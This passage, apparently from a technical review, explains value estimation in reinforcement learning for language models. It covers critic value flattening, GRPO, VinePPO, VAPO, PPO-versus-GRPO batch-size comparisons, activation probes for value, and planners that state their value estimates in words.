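With λ = 1, the critic learns only from the final result and bootstrapping disappears. But every token in an answer then has the same target, R, which is 1 or 0. Li and colleagues show that the critic's average squared error on one answer splits into two parts:

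average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate over the answer. The last term penalises variation within the answer. Suppose the critic gives 0.3 early in a correct answer and 0.9 later. The average squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and it would fall to 0.16 if the critic gave 0.6 in both places.

Over many answers that pass through the same state, the critic's squared error is lowest when it gives the true probability of success, so flat values are not the best solution overall. But a long unfinished answer rarely occurs twice, so the critic usually sees only one result for each state and has to generalise. Neighbouring states also share almost all of their tokens, and Li and colleagues found that training on them changes the critic's weights in nearly the same direction.

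The researchers call this outcome *value flattening*. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the success rate of sampled continuations often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's estimate barely moved or moved in the opposite direction. The same thing happened in the game FrozenLake, where they could compute the true values. As they enlarged the maze without changing the training, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate.

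### Comparing whole answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is correct, GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other three an advantage of −0.58. It therefore rewards a pointless digression in the correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem. The model also learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same reward. The group's average reward estimates only the value of the question before the model has written anything.

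Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that most open-source developers stopped using critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. GRPO needs less memory and is simpler to program.

### Sampling continuations instead

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic in PPO with sampling. The language model completes each unfinished answer nine times, and the method uses the share of correct completions as that unfinished answer's value. People can read these completions, as they can replay the simulated futures behind some planners' leaf values.

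They also measured how accurate PPO's critic was. They estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations and counted the critic's or the sampling method's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of it. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training, while the sampling method's stayed between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five possible next steps barely more often than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where the text was less like its training data.

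This critic looked well trained because it scored 0.7 to 0.9 on a standard measure of how well a critic predicts returns. But a critic can probably score well on that measure by separating easy questions from hard ones. Li and colleagues later found that PPO critics got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones during training, while their estimates varied less within each answer.

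The sampling method's high accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because it must come mostly from states where success or failure is already nearly certain. With nine continuations, the estimate is always a multiple of one ninth, so it can never be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5.

Sampling made each round of training take up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But each round was more effective, so on the same hardware the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time and the larger one in about two thirds. Sampling takes more compute as answers get longer, and later reasoning models often give much longer answers.

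### Repairing the critic

VAPO kept the critic and changed its training. It first trains the critic on finished answers from a fixed language model, so that the critic does not start from a reward model's scores. From then on, the critic learns only from final results. The language model's updates still use bootstrapping, but λ depends on the length of the answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.5 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.998. At the first token, the estimate based entirely on the final result then has a weight of about 0.14, compared with practically zero for a fixed λ of 0.95.

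VAPO scored 60.4 on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ordinary PPO scored 5 with the same 32-billion-parameter model, and the best earlier method without a critic scored about 50. VAPO also changed how the language model explores and trained it to imitate its own correct answers, so the critic does not account for the whole gain.

Li and colleagues use a simpler remedy for value flattening, training the critic on only three widely spaced positions in each answer. The critic's squared error, measured against sampled values, fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through an answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. Much of the error remained, but the language models trained with this critic also improved. *S3AC* (2026) improves how the critic is initialised and trained, uses its estimates to choose training questions, and applies these methods to models of up to 397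 billion parameters.

### When a critic pays off

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the *batch size*, the number of answers or attempts the system collects before each update. Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise but does not remove a critic's bias. They approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction by

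c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν (nu) measures the noise, and c is the highest agreement possible with an unlimited batch. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 answers, PPO's agreement is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.37. With 1,024 answers, PPO's is 0.76 and GRPO's is 0.85. The two would have equal agreement at about 433 answers.

The training results broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, where a model operated a computer through typed commands, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

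The comparison also shows when a critic saves computing time. In the computer tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, 91 GPU-hours against 342. With a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO in 18% to 29% less computing time. The computer-task results come from one training run for each setting. Critics are therefore useful again in 2026, mainly when each attempt takes a lot of computing and batches have to be small.

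These critics had access to the reference solution or the hidden tests used for grading. The language model did not have this information, and a planner's value function would not have it either. Such a critic can improve training, but it cannot supply leaf values for a new problem with no known solution.

### Value signals inside the language model

A language model's activations may already contain a value estimate. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) recovered information about value from the activations of several models and used it in training instead of a separate critic's estimate.

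Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the units that carry this information. They trained a small network on one layer's activations to predict whether the answer would be correct, then removed the inputs it relied on least. Its predictions hardly got worse even when less than 1% of the units remained. They call the remaining units "value neurons".

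The predictions were modestly accurate when the model had read only the question. In 67% of pairs, a question the model went on to answer correctly received a higher score than one it got wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting from question length alone gave 62%, and for one of the four models it was more accurate than using the value neurons. Part of the signal may therefore be a rough measure of difficulty.

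To test whether the value neurons matter, the researchers set 1% of a layer's units to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the value neurons lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Removing random units left it at 74.6%, and the most damaging of the other selections lowered it to 65.8%. In one layer, removing the value neurons hardly affected the recall of facts but worsened performance on all three reasoning tests.

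This shows that the model's reasoning depends on these units, but not that it depends on them because they represent value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have unusually large activations. Reasoning answers are also longer than factual ones, so a general fault has more chances to cause an error in them.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined whether models act on the values that a probe can find. Three language models moved through a small grid with hidden obstacles and shopped on a simulated website. In the grid, the researchers defined an action's value by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. On the website, they calculated the value of each possible click by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the rewards.

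In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2%. On the website, these figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. Similarly, Leela's value output in chess often favoured the correct move in puzzles that its move output got wrong.

Pushing the activations in the direction the probe used to read the values had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations naturally differ when action values differ, for example when a cell is blocked instead of free. Adding those differences in later layers changed the choices more reliably than random changes of the same size. When they used the probe to select the action to favour, the weakest model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two gained 6 and 9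 percentage points.

The researchers had trained the probe on correct distances, so it added outside knowledge about which move to favour. The gains therefore do not prove that the models started using values of their own. In the grid, the system also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Guiding a search with value estimates

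Xu and colleagues also used activations to guide a search. They trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer, a form of TD error. At each step, the model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph and continued from the one with the highest score, until it reached an answer. Because all four candidates follow the same text, the one with the largest gain in value also has the highest value.

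| How the system chose | Average accuracy of three models |
|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 61.3% |
| Random choice among four candidates | 66.1% |
| The model's own estimate that a candidate is correct | 67.3% |
| Probe's predicted change in value | 72.3% |

The probe improved the choice among candidates the system had already written, but the table does not show a gain when the amount of computation is equal. A random choice needs only one candidate, so the guided search wrote about four times as much text to gain 6.2 points. The system could have used that computation to write several complete answers and take a vote. The researchers tested voting, which averaged 65.0%, but a fair comparison would require both methods to write the same total amount of text. They also trained the probe on problems from the same benchmark and used its best layer, which may have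 improved its results.

As in other searches, choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates, and here the system makes such a choice at every paragraph.

Formal mathematics limits the harm from wrong value estimates, because a program can check every step of a finished proof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in the Lean language, uses a tree search guided by a network that suggests steps and estimates the value of what remains to be proved. A wrong estimate can slow the search or make it miss a proof, but the checker will still reject any invalid proof.

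### Values written in words

A planner can also prompt a language model to give a value as text. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner in which one language model suggests actions, predicts their results and evaluates the leaves. After each attempt at a task, the planner records short facts, such as the position of a hole in FrozenLake. It typically looks three steps ahead with up to four actions at each step, which gives up to 64 leaves. It scores actions in the usual way, by simulated rewards plus a discounted leaf value, with a small penalty for each step. The prompt instructs the model to write a "thought" before each leaf value.

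The written facts clearly affect the planner's behaviour. In FrozenLake, an agent without facts or look-ahead had a total return of −265. Adding the facts raised it to 20, and adding look-ahead as well raised it to 32, although the uncertainty ranges of these two results overlap. In a small crafting game, look-ahead made almost no difference once the agent had the facts, with returns of 150.3 and 149.7. A user can dispute a fact such as "there is a hole at row 1, column 1", correct it and run the planner again.

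It is harder to tell whether the thought written before each value influences it. The thought can do so because it comes first, but the model also receives the observation, the facts and the recent history, and could arrive at the same number from those alone. Holt and colleagues' main experiments measured the planner's returns, which don't show whether the thought influenced the value.

One check is whether the value estimate follows from the thought. If the goal is three steps away according to the thought, the only reward is 1 for reaching it and γ is 0.9, the value should be 0.9² = 0.81. If the model gave 0.3 instead, that would show that something else affected the estimate. An estimate of 0.81 would give the user a prediction to check, but would not prove that the thought produced it. To test that, a researcher could change "three steps" to "ten steps", leave everything else alone and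 see whether the value falls to about 0.39.

A related experiment shows that text does not always determine a model's judgement. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), models read about visits to two zones while researchers pushed their activations in a positive or negative direction in only one of the zones. In one version, the text was the same regardless of the push, yet the push still affected which zone all but two of the tested models preferred. A reader could not have explained that preference from the text alone. The experiment concerned positive and negative associations rather than expected returns, and the models did not write a reason before giving a number. A direct test of Holt's planner would keep the written thought fixed, alter the activations behind it and check whether the value changed.
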